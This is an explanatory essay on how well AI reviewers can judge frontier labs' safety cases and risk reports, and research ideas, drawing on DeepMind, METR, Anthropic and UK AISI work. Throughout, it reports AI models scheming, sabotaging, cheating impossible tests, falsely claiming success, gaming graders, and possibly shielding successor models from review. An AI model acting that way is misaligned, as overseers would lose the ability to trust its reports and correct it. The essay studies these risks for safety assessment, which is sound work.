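No such comparison seems to exist for the safety documents of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models. But outside experts have published a few detailed reviews of these documents. The reviews show what an AI reviewer would have to notice, including promised evidence that is missing from a document.

### DeepMind's argument that Gemini can't scheme

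In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's published safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. DeepMind argues that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Six reviewers each worked on the case for about a day a week over three months. They followed Assurance 2.0, a method that requires a case to leave no credible doubt that could change its conclusion.

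DeepMind's argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and how people oversee it).
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed tests of these abilities, so it lacks at least one of them.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. Several of the reviewers' concerns are about what the conclusion covers. DeepMind doesn't define "severe harm" in the case, so the reviewers used their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. DeepMind limits the case to internal deployment, but this could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, with its 185,000 employees and its control over Android, Chrome and Search. It is also unclear how long the case stays valid. Situational awareness makes a model more useful,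 so ordinary product development could increase it and undermine the case.

The most instructive gap is in the first premise. DeepMind argues that an AI would need such exceptional stealth because humans under default oversight, meaning a company's ordinary checks on its staff, cannot cause severe harm. An AI under similar checks would therefore have to be better at hiding than nearly all humans. DeepMind labels its evidence for this step "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, with no formal threat model, worked example or case study.

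They then searched for counterexamples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and caused losses of more than $460 million. In each case, one bad change to a critical system got past the ordinary checks without any stealth.

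Of the two incidents, only the CrowdStrike failure meets the reviewers' own definition of severe harm. Both were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate harm. But if careless changes get through, a deliberate change that looks careless probably can too, and a saboteur has to stay hidden only until the change takes effect. This would take some stealth, but less than the most skilled humans have.

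If Gemini wouldn't need stealth to cause severe harm, it doesn't matter whether it lacks that ability, and the case has to rest on situational awareness alone. The support for that part is also thin. The reviewers judged that DeepMind's sources show that situational awareness is relevant to safety and comes in degrees, but not that severe harm requires at least a "basic" level of it.

### How much a failed test proves

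Barrett and colleagues asked how much more likely each test result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. The ratings for situational awareness followed the same pattern.

The reviewers gave no probabilities because they considered them too subjective, but invented ones show how much the quality of the tests matters. Suppose a model without the ability fails the tests 95% of the time and a model with it fails 30% of the time. Someone who was 50% confident that a model lacked the ability should be 76% confident after it fails (0.95/(0.95 + 0.30)). If a capable model would fail 70% of the time, because the tests are too unlike deployment or too easy to fail on purpose, that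 person should be only 58% confident.

An AI reviewer could plausibly do much of this work. Checking whether a paper contains the evidence it promises requires only the paper. However, AI reviewers of journal articles sometimes reported that passages were missing when they were there, and in Litvak's test every system overlooked the same seven omissions. Finding the CrowdStrike example takes broad knowledge of other industries, which language models have. The six reviewers first read separately and noted their doubts, and their combined notes already contained much of what they later developed. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance noticed more. The reviewers don't report how far their six lists overlapped, which would have been a start on a human baseline.

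The review also has limits as a standard for judging AI reviewers. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind intended the case as research or as the basis for a release, so they applied the stricter standard, that of a release. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a good way to find doubts but makes the number of doubts a poor measure of how bad the case is. They also didn't say how confident they were overall that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe, because they thought the argument had to be logically sound first.

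### Agreeing with a conclusion but not its argument

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives separate ratings to a developer's reasoning, its presentation of the evidence, and the claim itself. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that included a section on automated research and development. It argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. These are the main ratings in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026):

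| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research in key fields, or come very close | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | – | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The risk would also be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | – | Agree |

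METR accepts the starting point in the first row and the conclusion in the third, but is uncertain about the step between them. The term for this kind of doubt in assurance cases is an undercutting defeater. AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it, for example if models did all the engineering and ran and analysed all the experiments while people chose the direction.

Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research was a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have looked the same whether all 16 had put the chance at 40% or at 1%. METR recommends adding an option for a chance below 1%.

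Five employees first gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. But following up only on the worrying answers can shift the result in just one direction, because Anthropic would not have contacted an employee who misread the question and answered "unlikely".

One of the five participants never directly gave the reassuring answer, yet Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) therefore also lists how the evidence was presented as a significant issue. The table comes from an updated version of the review, in which METR assumes that Anthropic will correct its sentence about the participants.

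METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model was not capable enough, and because there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field after months of public use. The evidence from public use did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. METR (2026) also agreed with a separate Anthropic report that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low, but it called several supporting claims weak and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks.

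Reviewers were less critical of the argument in Anthropic's first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assesses the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. According to the report, Anthropic's internal reviewers and METR both agreed with its assessment of the level of risk but questioned some of the argument and evidence. One of Anthropic's three general claims was that Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR counters that the model might not need to write down simple reasoning about a misaligned goal, so people who read its written reasoning could miss it. METR still considered the evidence strong enough overall, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

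METR agreed with the conclusions of all three Anthropic documents, although it found the argument adequate in the 2025 pilot and inadequate in the section on automated research. An AI reviewer that approved everything would match METR's conclusions every time. A single score would also not show what the developer should do next, which was to tighten some claims after the 2025 pilot and to find better evidence for the section on automated research.

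The correct verdict on the automated-research section depends on whether the reviewer is judging its conclusion, its argument or both, so anyone who tests an AI reviewer on these documents has to decide that in advance. Buhl and colleagues describe a rule under which a system counts as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. The section would fail under that rule, even though METR thinks its conclusion is true. Anthropic might object that it never claimed to meet such a standard. Bowman and colleagues chose the name "risk report" because they were describing the existing risk, not arguing that it was below a set level.

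These reviews are also not independent enough to provide a human baseline. METR had a draft of Anthropic's internal review when it assessed the pilot report. Anthropic also revised the report in response to comments, which helped reduce METR's list from 6 significant and 17 minor issues to 3 and 9. For the 2026 review of automated research, Anthropic could veto publication. It allowed a critical review to be published without redactions, but a veto could still make reviewers more cautious, and METR wants developers to have only the right to redact in future.

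### Claude reviews Anthropic's system card

No published study seems to have measured how accurately an AI reviewer judges a frontier developer's safety case or risk report. The closest thing is an experiment described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic gave a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, a near-final draft of the card's alignment section, which covers whether Opus 4.8 has harmful goals or behaviours. Mythos Preview could search many of the company's internal Slack channels, including most of the discussion behind the section, and could delegate work to other AI agents. Anthropic asked it to compare the draft with those discussions and report misrepresentations or important omissions.

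Mythos Preview called the draft "broadly accurate and candid" and reported no false statements or bad-faith omissions. It also raised three specific points:

- None of the tests looked specifically for training-gaming, or behaving well in training only to get a good score. The draft should therefore be more careful in concluding that the model's speculation about its graders had not affected its behaviour.
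- The draft should more clearly connect two findings about Opus 4.8 stopping work early and presenting this as a matter of principle.
- The authors should confirm that one claim about late training held for the version they were releasing.

Anthropic considered the review broadly reasonable and agreed that better measurements of training-gaming would be desirable. The first point is the kind of gap a human assessor should find, between what the tests measured and what the draft concludes.

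The experiment can't show how reliable such reviews are. Anthropic reports only one review, with no planted errors and no human reviewer doing the same task. Mythos Preview also had a narrower task than METR, because it had to judge whether the draft fairly represented what Anthropic's staff thought. A mistake that all the staff shared could therefore pass. Anthropic wrote in the prompt that it wanted the section to be "broadly accurate", and Mythos Preview used the same two words in its verdict. This may be a coincidence, but it would be easy to check by changing the prompt's wording.

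Anthropic also had to tell the model to avoid discussions of earlier reviews. Without that instruction, it found Claude's review of the same section for the previous model, Opus 4.7, and wrote a very similar one, so the agreement between the two reviews was not evidence that either was right. The earlier review mentioned time pressure, open questions about whether Opus 4.7 could tell that it was being tested, and limited evidence from internal use, according to the summary in longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*.

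A better test could use mistakes like the one METR found in the staff survey. The organisers would change some of the summaries in a risk report so that they no longer matched the underlying records, then count how many changes the AI reviewer and human experts each found. They would also count the false alarms each raised about the original report.

### Reviewers from the same model family

Anthropic developed both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, the model that Mythos Preview was helping to assess. Other parts of the assessment also used related models. To look for worrying behaviour, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand records of Opus 4.8's training and used tools based on Opus 4.7 to summarise and rate them. Anthropic's researchers also read some of the records, and outside partners ran their own tests.

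One concern is that an AI judge may favour models like itself. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic tested whether its models rate a conversation more highly when told that Claude wrote it. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 raised their ratings by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, while the older and smaller Haiku 4.5 showed a measurable bias. The small effect in the first two models is reassuring, but a model that ignores the label could still overlook a flaw because it reasons like the model it is judging.

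Such shared blind spots are the more serious problem. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of serious flaws. Together they miss 4% if their misses are independent, but 12% (0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8) if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Using a model from another company should help somewhat, but perhaps not much, since AI reviewers from different companies made many of the same criticisms of journal papers. A related model could also deliberately protect its successor if both had the same hidden goal. Nothing in the system card suggests this happened, but a favourable review from such a model would not be evidence against it.

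Independent reviewers can also have less access to evidence. Mythos Preview could read internal discussions that Anthropic would be unlikely to open to a competitor's model. An outside organisation could solve this by running its own AI reviewer on the same confidential material, much as METR's staff read non-public evidence. Outside review doesn't always happen, though. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the trust that can request an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had not done so.

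### The argument that errors would go undetected

Even a reviewer with full access and no bias depends on the research behind a safety case. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this research could be misleading without anyone noticing. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, and each generation of agents helps estimate the probability that the next is scheming. They assume that the agents are not sabotaging the work.

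Their argument has four main premises:

1. Safety assessments depend on fuzzy tasks in which human judgement is systematically flawed.
2. Training AI systems on human approval leaves the errors that human reviewers miss.
3. Pieces of evidence share errors, so together they prove less than they seem to.
4. Developers can't safely find the remaining errors by deploying the model and seeing what goes wrong.

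If all four hold, a developer could have a large body of research that has passed careful human review and still release a dangerous model.

### Are human judgements systematically flawed?

Developers can't test a powerful model by giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe, so they measure substitutes, such as honesty in a test or the behaviour of a weaker model. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about deployment. The reviewers of DeepMind's case lowered their rating from moderate to weak support at this step.

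The first premise requires most experts to make mistakes in the same direction. Safety researchers often disagreed when comparing project proposals, but this doesn't establish the premise, because unrelated mistakes largely cancel out when many people's judgements are averaged. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of 19th-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. This shows that a whole field can share a mistake, but not how often AI safety researchers do. METR's doubts about Anthropic's survey are more relevant. After running randomised experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity, METR is sceptical that people can judge such effects on their own work. Surveying more people won't correct the error if they all err in the same direction.

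Some fuzzy tasks become manageable with enough effort. In the dataset of conceptual arguments, experts who discussed critiques for seven or eight hours settled most of their large disagreements. Bowkis and colleagues accept that tasks vary in how hard they are to supervise, and they suggest structured discussion as one improvement, though they expect it to be insufficient. They don't measure how hard the judgements in a safety case are to supervise. The first premise is plausible for the hardest judgements, such as how a model will behave when it is far more capable than anything tested, but less plausible for many smaller ones.

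### What training on approval does to errors

To illustrate the second premise, suppose an AI agent's research contains 100 errors, of which human reviewers would notice 80. Suppose also that training on the reviewers' approval removes 72 of those 80 errors and none of the other 20. The total falls from 100 errors to 28, but the share that reviewers would catch falls from 80% to 29% (8 of 28).

The remaining errors are much harder to find, but training has not added any, and the reviewers miss 20 errors in both cases. The danger so far is that reviewers see fewer errors and become too trusting. The research itself would get worse only if training created new hidden errors, for instance by rewarding an agent for making a weak result sound convincing. Bowkis and colleagues expect some pressure of this kind, but the weaker claim, that reviewers become too trusting, is easier to defend.

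Current evidence is mixed. Bowkis and colleagues cite impossible programming tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These failures show that models produce misleading work, but people caught them, so they don't show that such work gets past reviewers. In about 0.1% of the training episodes that Anthropic reviewed, Opus 4.8's reasoning included guesses about what would earn a good grade, even if that wasn't what the task asked for. Anthropic worries that the model may prioritize appearing to succeed over succeeding. But Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model never to misreport flawed results in one of Anthropic's honesty tests.

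Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones. An agent could make a mistake that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the tested model that it is in a test. Agents can also produce more research than people can check carefully, and may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow. An AI reviewer might help with the first two problems, because it can read every file and doesn't tire. But if its training rewarded it for agreeing with human reviewers, it may have learned to overlook the errors they miss.

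### Ten papers with one shared assumption

The third premise is the easiest to demonstrate. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. The figures below are invented. If the theory is right, a paper finds no sign of scheming in 90% of cases when the model is honest and in 30% when it is scheming. If the theory is wrong, a paper finds no sign of scheming in 90% of cases whether or not the model is scheming, so its result is uninformative. Before any research, the probability of scheming is 50%.

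| Papers that find no scheming | Probability of scheming if the theory is certainly right | Probability of scheming if the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9% |

If the theory is certain to be right, each paper triples the odds of honesty over scheming, so ten papers multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, the papers together can multiply the odds by at most 1/0.10, or 10. A thousand more papers of the same kind would still leave the probability of scheming at about 9%. Counting the papers as independent is a mistake because they all rely on the same theory, even though no paper in the example contains an error.

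One further paper that makes honesty three times as likely and doesn't use the theory would reduce the probability from 9% to about 3%, which the thousand papers could not do. Developers can therefore look for evidence with different weaknesses. Safety engineers already have methods for mapping known dependencies between pieces of evidence, but dependencies that nobody has noticed are harder to deal with. People can find some of these, as when the reviewers of DeepMind's case found that its stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. Another option is to base the decision on a few key studies, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an AI agent chooses the studies, someone has to trust its choice.

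### Can deployment reveal the errors safely?

In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. The fourth premise is that developers of very powerful AI can't wait for later experiments, because a mistake could lead them to release a misaligned system that causes a catastrophe before anyone corrects the mistake.

Deployment provides useful evidence about today's models. METR relied on this evidence when it agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4.6. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can test their methods on models weaker than humans, where the risk is low and misbehaviour is often easy to notice. Their premise is about later models, where it is stronger. A scheming model that could not yet succeed might behave well for months after release, so good behaviour in that time would be weak evidence of safety.

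An optimist can reply that developers can increase capability in small steps, limit what each new model can access, and learn from minor failures. This helps if dangerous behaviour appears gradually, but errors can also accumulate over many steps. If each generation's assessment had an independent 2% chance of a serious undetected mistake, the chance of at least one in ten generations would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

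The four premises together make undetected failure a real possibility, as Bowkis and colleagues claim. They don't estimate how likely it is or show that AI-assisted research would be less reliable than research by people alone, who also make systematic mistakes and work more slowly.

### Automating the checkable work first

Perhaps the best reply to the argument is to give AI agents only the parts of alignment research that people can check, such as writing code, running experiments and proving theorems. Researchers would then have more time for the difficult judgements. Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage of automation much like this, in which people still choose the direction of the research and assemble the safety assessment.

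They object that work which looks checkable often contains hidden judgements. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret ambiguous responses. Faster experiments also produce more evidence for people to weigh. The review of DeepMind's single published case took about four person-months, so expert judgement could quickly become the bottleneck.

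The objection is stronger for some results than for others. If an agent finds a prompt that makes a model sabotage a task, a researcher can run the prompt to confirm it, but if the agent finds nothing, the researcher has to judge whether it searched in the right places. Similarly, people can check an AI reviewer's specific criticism of a safety case against the documents, but they have to take "no serious problems found" largely on trust. Automating the search for reasons to doubt a case is therefore safer than automating the decision that none remain, provided that people keep searching too.

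Eventually, AI systems may have to make the difficult judgements as well. Developers could train them on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, but Bowkis and colleagues note that nobody can confirm this without a way to score the difficult task. Another approach, called scalable oversight, breaks a judgement into smaller questions that people can answer. For example, two AI systems could debate a claim until they disagree about only one step. Some of the smaller questions will still require judgement, and existing methods don't show how to combine the answers when their errors are related.

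Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could test parts of their argument now. In one, AI systems help non-experts judge work that is hard for them but easy for specialists, who provide the correct answers. In another, one team uses an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI help. This experiment could also use safety cases. It would test only whether the second team can find errors that the first team thought to hide, so it would miss mistakes that seem correct to both teams.

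## Selecting only the top-ranked research ideas

When someone has thousands of candidate ideas and can pursue only a few, it may be enough to pursue the ones an AI reviewer ranks highest. The reviewer doesn't have to judge every idea correctly for this to work. This design, called top-ranked selection, is common in systems that generate research ideas, because a model can write thousands of ideas while experts have time to read only a few dozen.

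### A tournament among AI-written ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran an early large test of the design in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics, such as reducing social bias in language models. Software then removed near-duplicates, which left only about 200 ideas per topic, so generating more would mostly have added repeats.

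The same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranked the remaining ideas in a five-round Swiss-system tournament. In each round, it compared pairs of ideas with similar scores and gave a point to the one it judged better. Si and colleagues had tested this ranker on 1,200 ICLR 2024 submissions about language models, rewritten as proposals. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. After a five-round tournament, the ten papers it ranked highest had an average score of 6.42 from human reviewers, and the ten it ranked lowest averaged 4.69.

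The team chose five rounds because that number gave the best result on these papers, so the 1.73-point gap is probably a little inflated. Four rounds gave a gap of 0.95 and six gave 1.30. The top ten are a fairly arbitrary choice too, because half of the unbeaten papers lose in each round, which would leave about 37 of the 1,200 tied as unbeaten after five. Some of the public reviews may also have been in the model's training data.

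A more basic problem is that a ranker could pass these tests just by recognising bad work. To select the best few ideas out of 200, it also has to tell good ideas from better ones.

### The model's picks and a person's picks

For the main experiment, Si and colleagues took 49 top-ranked AI ideas and matched them by topic with 49 ideas from human experts. The lead author also chose 49 ideas by hand from the AI-written pool, and 17 of these were among the 49 top-ranked ideas. Random selection would have produced an overlap of about two, so the ranking and the author's choices reflected some of the same qualities, but about two thirds of the ideas in each selection were missing from the other.

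A group of 79 researchers then scored the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from:

| Average score | Human-written | AI-written, picked by the AI ranker | AI-written, picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

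The person's picks did better than the ranker's on every measure. The overall difference of 0.49 points understates the advantage because 17 ideas were picked by both. Over the 32 ideas that differ, the difference is about 0.75 points, or a little more than two standard errors. However, only one person made the selection, and another expert might have done worse.

Si and colleagues also tested whether AI judges could tell the best-scoring quarter of all these ideas from the worst. Their own ranker got 53.3% right, while one half of the human reviewers predicted the other half's verdicts with 56.1% accuracy. The reported percentages suggest a test of only 60 ideas, so 53.3% could easily reflect either chance or a modest ability. The test was also harder than the tournament because the ranker had already picked many of these ideas, so they were probably alike in the qualities it selects for.

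### Carrying out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea from the earlier study. AI had written 24 of the ideas. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Four or five new reviewers then scored each project without knowing whether a person or an AI had come up with the idea.

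| Average score | AI-written ideas, before | AI-written ideas, after | Human-written ideas, before | Human-written ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI-written ideas lost their lead and ended up slightly behind the human ideas, though 43 projects are too few to establish that the human ideas were better. The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, and this difference is statistically significant on all four measures.

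Reviewers of the original ideas had often assumed that the method would work, and some said so. Some AI-written ideas were also too ambitious. One included a study with native speakers of several languages, which was a major reason for its high excitement scores. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers dropped a human study from six AI-written ideas in this way, but the result holds without those six ideas.

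Selection may explain some of the larger fall. The AI-written ideas were the few per cent of their pool that looked most promising to the ranker. Most of the human experts came up with their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. If an idea sounds better than it is, the ranker and a human reader may both rate it highly for the same reason, and the weakness appears only when someone runs the experiment.

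The correlation between overall scores before and after the projects were carried out was −0.09 for the AI-written ideas and 0.16 for the human-written ones. With only 24 AI-written ideas, the 95% interval for their correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.3. Ideas that have already passed a selection are also closer in quality, which makes them harder to rank. Still, these results give no evidence that experts can predict a project's outcome well from a page or two of text, and an AI reviewer reads the same text.

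### Newer judges of research ideas

Later systems have kept the design. According to *MIRAI* (2026), *The AI Scientist*, a system that automates the whole research process, refines its own ideas and then filters them for novelty. *SciDER* (2026), which presents another such system, describes selecting from a small pool of ideas by an AI judge's scores as "effectively random". The system therefore has the judge rank the ideas, which removes any drift in how leniently the judge scores from one run to the next. But SciDER then converts the ranks to scores, so the first-ranked idea gets a score of 1 even if the whole group is poor.

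*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test. In it, 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 blind comparisons of AI-written ideas, and 14 language models judged such pairs too. The best model reached 72.6% on the benchmark's measure of agreement about overall quality, and most stayed below 70%. The gap between the models and the scientists was clearest on feasibility.

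The best model's score is higher than the rate at which the experts agreed with one another, 56.8%. However, the experts could also answer "tie" or "both bad", and the two figures probably count those answers differently. With only two possible answers, 56.8% agreement would give a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.14, but Chen and colleagues report 0.61.

The 72.6% figure may also overstate how well the model would choose among ideas from one pool. Each pair in the arena came from two different systems, and some systems were much better than others. The language model DeepSeek V3.2 had a rating of 1,099.5 alone and 1,276.5 inside the agent AI-Researcher. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means experts would prefer the agent's idea about 73% of the time. A judge could do well by recognising the stronger system's style. In top-ranked selection, all the candidates usually come from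 one system, so the judge can't rely on that clue.

The weakness on feasibility fits what happened when researchers carried out the ideas. Human readers may not correct it, since reviewers' overall scores in the 2024 study correlated at 0.85 with excitement and at only 0.10 with feasibility.

### What a correlation of 0.5 buys

The benefit of selecting only the top-ranked ideas depends mainly on how strongly the AI score correlates with true quality. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation for quality bands, that the two are jointly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An idea's expected quality is then its score times the correlation r. The top tenth by score has an average score of 1.755, so with r = 0.5 its average quality is about 0.88 standard deviations above the mean, a large gain over choosing at random. However, only about 32% of the selected ideas belong to the true top tenth,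 and about 16% are worse than average.

Selecting only the top-ranked ideas works well for finding some good ones. Someone who takes the 20 top-ranked ideas from a pool of 200 gets six or seven of the 20 best and about three that are below average. If they carry out five of the selected ideas, the chance that at least one is among the 20 best is about 85%, compared with 41% for five ideas picked at random from the pool.

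Selecting only the top-ranked ideas is a poor way to find a particular good idea. Any given idea among the 20 best has only about a one-in-three chance of selection, and even the best of the 200 is among the 20 selected only slightly more than half the time. Someone who wants a few worthwhile projects can accept this and ignore the good ideas that fall just below the cut-off. But missing a particular idea would be a serious problem if it mattered far more than the rest, such as the only proposal to test for a dangerous behaviour.

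A correlation of 0.5 is plausible for finished papers. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured a correlation of 0.50 between their AI reviewer's scores and human scores for 100 ICLR 2025 submissions, but they had left out papers with middling scores, which usually raises a correlation. The correlation is probably lower for ideas, since it never exceeded 0.35 for the AI judges that Bao and colleagues prompted to rate hypotheses. At a correlation of 0.3, the selected tenth of ideas averages 0.53 standard deviations above the mean in quality, and only about 22% of those ideas belong to the true top tenth.

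### Adding a human stage

Alternatively, the AI reviewer could choose a longer list and experts could make the final choice. At a correlation of 0.5, the top 30% by AI score contains about 65% of the true top tenth. In a pool of 200, experts would read 60 ideas, including about 13 of the 20 best, but even experts with perfect judgement would miss the other seven because they would never see them.

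The result then depends on the experts. This table compares ways of choosing a final tenth. The third row assumes that the human scores also have a correlation of 0.5 with quality and that human and AI errors are unrelated:

| How the final tenth is chosen | Average quality (standard deviations above the mean) | Share in the true top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 10% |
| By AI score alone | 0.88 | 32% |
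| AI shortlist of 30%, then the average of AI and human scores | 1.1 | 40% |
| AI shortlist of 30%, then a judge who makes no mistakes | 1.6 | 65% |

An ordinary human judge helps, but much less than a perfect one. If the human and AI errors are correlated at 0.5, the 40% falls to about 36%, so the human stage adds only four percentage points. The errors could be correlated if both judges like ideas that are exciting on paper but can't be done. A small trial, such as a week's pilot experiment, might be a better final stage because it would provide evidence that neither judge had.

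### When a reviewer can't tell good from excellent

The arithmetic assumes that the AI reviewer ranks ideas equally well at every level of quality. That assumption is optimistic, since recent models failed to distinguish oral papers from posters at ICLR 2026 and did little better than chance on TASTE's pairs of safety proposals.

Two reviewers whose scores have the same correlation with quality can differ greatly in how well they pick the top ideas. As an extreme case, suppose a reviewer correctly sorts ideas into the better and worse halves of the pool but doesn't rank them within each half. Its verdicts have a correlation of 0.80 with quality, which would be excellent in any of the studies so far. But every idea in the better half ties for first place, so if someone picks a tenth of the pool at random from that half, only 20% of the picks will belong to the true top tenth on average. A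 reviewer with the same correlation whose scores were jointly normal with quality would reach about 56%.

Even the reviewer with a correlation of 0.5 does better than this one, with 32%. A single correlation over the whole pool is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer can select the best ideas. In a better test, experts would judge the AI's top-ranked ideas and a random sample of the others, without knowing which is which. This would test the reviewer on the ideas people would act on.

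The tied reviewer is still useful for discarding the worse half of the ideas. When an AI reviewer is much better at spotting weak work than at recognising the best, it makes sense to use it to produce a long shortlist and have people choose the best ideas from it.

### Why selected ideas disappoint

The selected tenth of ideas score an average of 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, but their quality averages only half as far above it. The difference comes from the selection, not from any bias in the reviewer. A top score is often partly luck, as with the experts' highest ratings at The Unjournal, so selecting the highest scores favors ideas that were scored too high.

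The top-ranked idea from a larger pool is better on average, but its score also overstates its quality by more. If scores and quality have a correlation of 0.5, the top-ranked idea out of 20 has an expected score 1.87 standard deviations above the mean and an expected quality of 0.93, compared with 2.75 and 1.37 for the top-ranked idea out of 200. Someone who knows the correlation can correct for this by halving the scores, but the correction fails once authors start writing for the reviewer.

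Suppose a tenth of the authors learn to raise their scores by one standard deviation without improving their ideas. They would take about a third of the places in the selected tenth. Their selected ideas would average 0.55 standard deviations above the mean in quality, compared with 0.94 for the other selected ideas. The effect would be much smaller in a process that accepted most submissions, because most of these authors would have been accepted without the higher scores.

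A system can also mislead its own judge without anyone intending it to. SciDER keeps its top-ranked ideas, has a model improve and combine them, ranks the results again and repeats the process. Each round can improve the ideas, but it can also make them more appealing to the judge for reasons unrelated to quality. Only a separate judge or an experiment could show how much the ideas had improved.

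Resubmission has a similar effect. If an unchanged paper has a 30% chance of passing each time and the reviewer's errors vary between attempts, it has an 88% chance of passing at least once in six attempts.

### Do AI reviewers prefer AI-written papers?

In *LLM-REVal*, Li and colleagues simulated a conference with 100 human papers from ICLR and 100 AI-written papers on the same subjects. An AI review team built on DeepSeek-R1 scored the papers and accepted those with an average score of at least 6. It accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human ones. When two papers covered the same subject, the AI-written paper scored higher 66% of the time and the human paper 26%, and the rest were ties.

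Li and colleagues also had people judge the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps, in which the AI-written papers averaged 6.5 and the human papers 5.7. People preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI-written one in 33.3%. These percentages would fit 17 and 10 votes out of 30, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time. This is weak evidence that people prefer the human papers, but it does not support the AI reviewer's strong preference for the AI-written ones.

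Li and colleagues chose the pairs with the largest gaps, where the AI reviewer's errors were probably unusually large, so people and the AI reviewer would disagree less over a random sample of pairs. But top-ranked selection acts on large gaps, so these 15 pairs are more relevant to it than 15 random ones.

The AI-written papers had another advantage. The system that wrote them ran no experiments and instead had a model predict the results. Invented results can be as clean and favourable as the paper needs, so the AI reviewer may have been rewarding good results rather than AI prose. Either way, it accepted most of these papers despite their invented results.

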